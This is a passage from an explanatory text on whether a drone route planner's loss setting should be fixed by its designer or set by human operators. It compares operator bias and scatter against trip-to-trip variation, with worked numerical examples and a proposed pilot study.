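Suppose the planner has so many routes that its choice shifts smoothly as L changes. Near the true L, the time lost by moving to a slightly safer route is almost equal to the value of the added safety, so a small error in L costs very little. Each further step away is a worse bargain than the last, and the waste grows with the square of the error:

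waste per trip ≈ ½ × s × (L entered − true L)²

where s is how much the chance of loss falls when L rises by one. Doubling the error therefore makes the waste four times as large.

A fixed L is wrong whenever the cargo is unusual. Its average squared error is the variance of the true L from trip to trip, plus the square of any gap between the fixed value and the average true L. An operator's average squared error also has two parts. One is the square of their bias, which is how far their entries are too high or too low on average. The other is the variance of their errors around that average. Ignoring the time it takes to choose a value, control helps when

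variance of true L + (designer's gap)² > (operator's bias)² + variance of operator's errors

Suppose the true L averages 400 with a standard deviation of 100, and the designer has fixed the setting at 400. The left side is then 100², or 10,000. For an operator with no bias, whose errors have a standard deviation of 60, the right side is 3,600, so operator control removes almost two thirds of the waste. If the same operator enters values that are 100 too low on average, the right side rises to 13,600 and the fixed setting is better. This operator can still tell a valuable cargo from an ordinary one, but the bias adds more waste than that knowledge removes. The two sides are equal when the bias is 80.

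Bias is easier to correct than scattered errors. If owners know that an operator's values are 100 too low, they could add 100 to each, as long as the operator doesn't notice and start entering lower ones. No similar correction works for errors that are sometimes high and sometimes low. If all the trips are alike and the designer has chosen L well, the left side is zero, so even a very good operator can only match the fixed setting.

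With only routes A, B and C, the effect of an operator's errors depends on how often they cross a switching point. In the earlier example, where one trip in ten carries a tissue sample, flying the samples by A saves an average of 0.6 minutes per trip. An operator who always recognises samples loses all of that benefit by sending 3% of ordinary parcels by C, wasting 22 minutes on each. If the owners set a lower bound of 150 on L, the worst remaining mistake is choosing A for an ordinary parcel, which wastes 3 minutes. The operator can then make that mistake on up to 22% of ordinary parcels before control does more harm than good.

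The time spent choosing L also counts. If every flight waits one minute while the operator decides, the delay is longer than the 0.6 minutes the choice could save. If the operator stops only for the samples, the delay averages 0.1 minutes per trip and most of the benefit remains.

The left side of the condition also shrinks if the operator has another way to pass on what they know. This may be one reason settings made so little measurable difference in the experiment by Clare and colleagues. When the orders changed, the right weights changed a great deal, but even the fixed group could respond by requesting searches, modifying schedules and refusing launches. Similarly, a drone operator without a dial might reject route B for a tissue sample and ask for the next safest route. A dial would then only save the operator from having to do this each time.

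The drone's owners could estimate most of these quantities before giving anyone control. For a few weeks, operators would write down the L they would choose for each trip while the planner kept using 400. For a sample of those trips, the owners would later decide what L should have been, knowing exactly what the cargo was but not what the operators had written. Comparing the two sets of figures would give the variance of the true L and each operator's bias and scatter. It would miss any change in behaviour caused by having real control, so the owners should repeat the comparison once operators can set L themselves.
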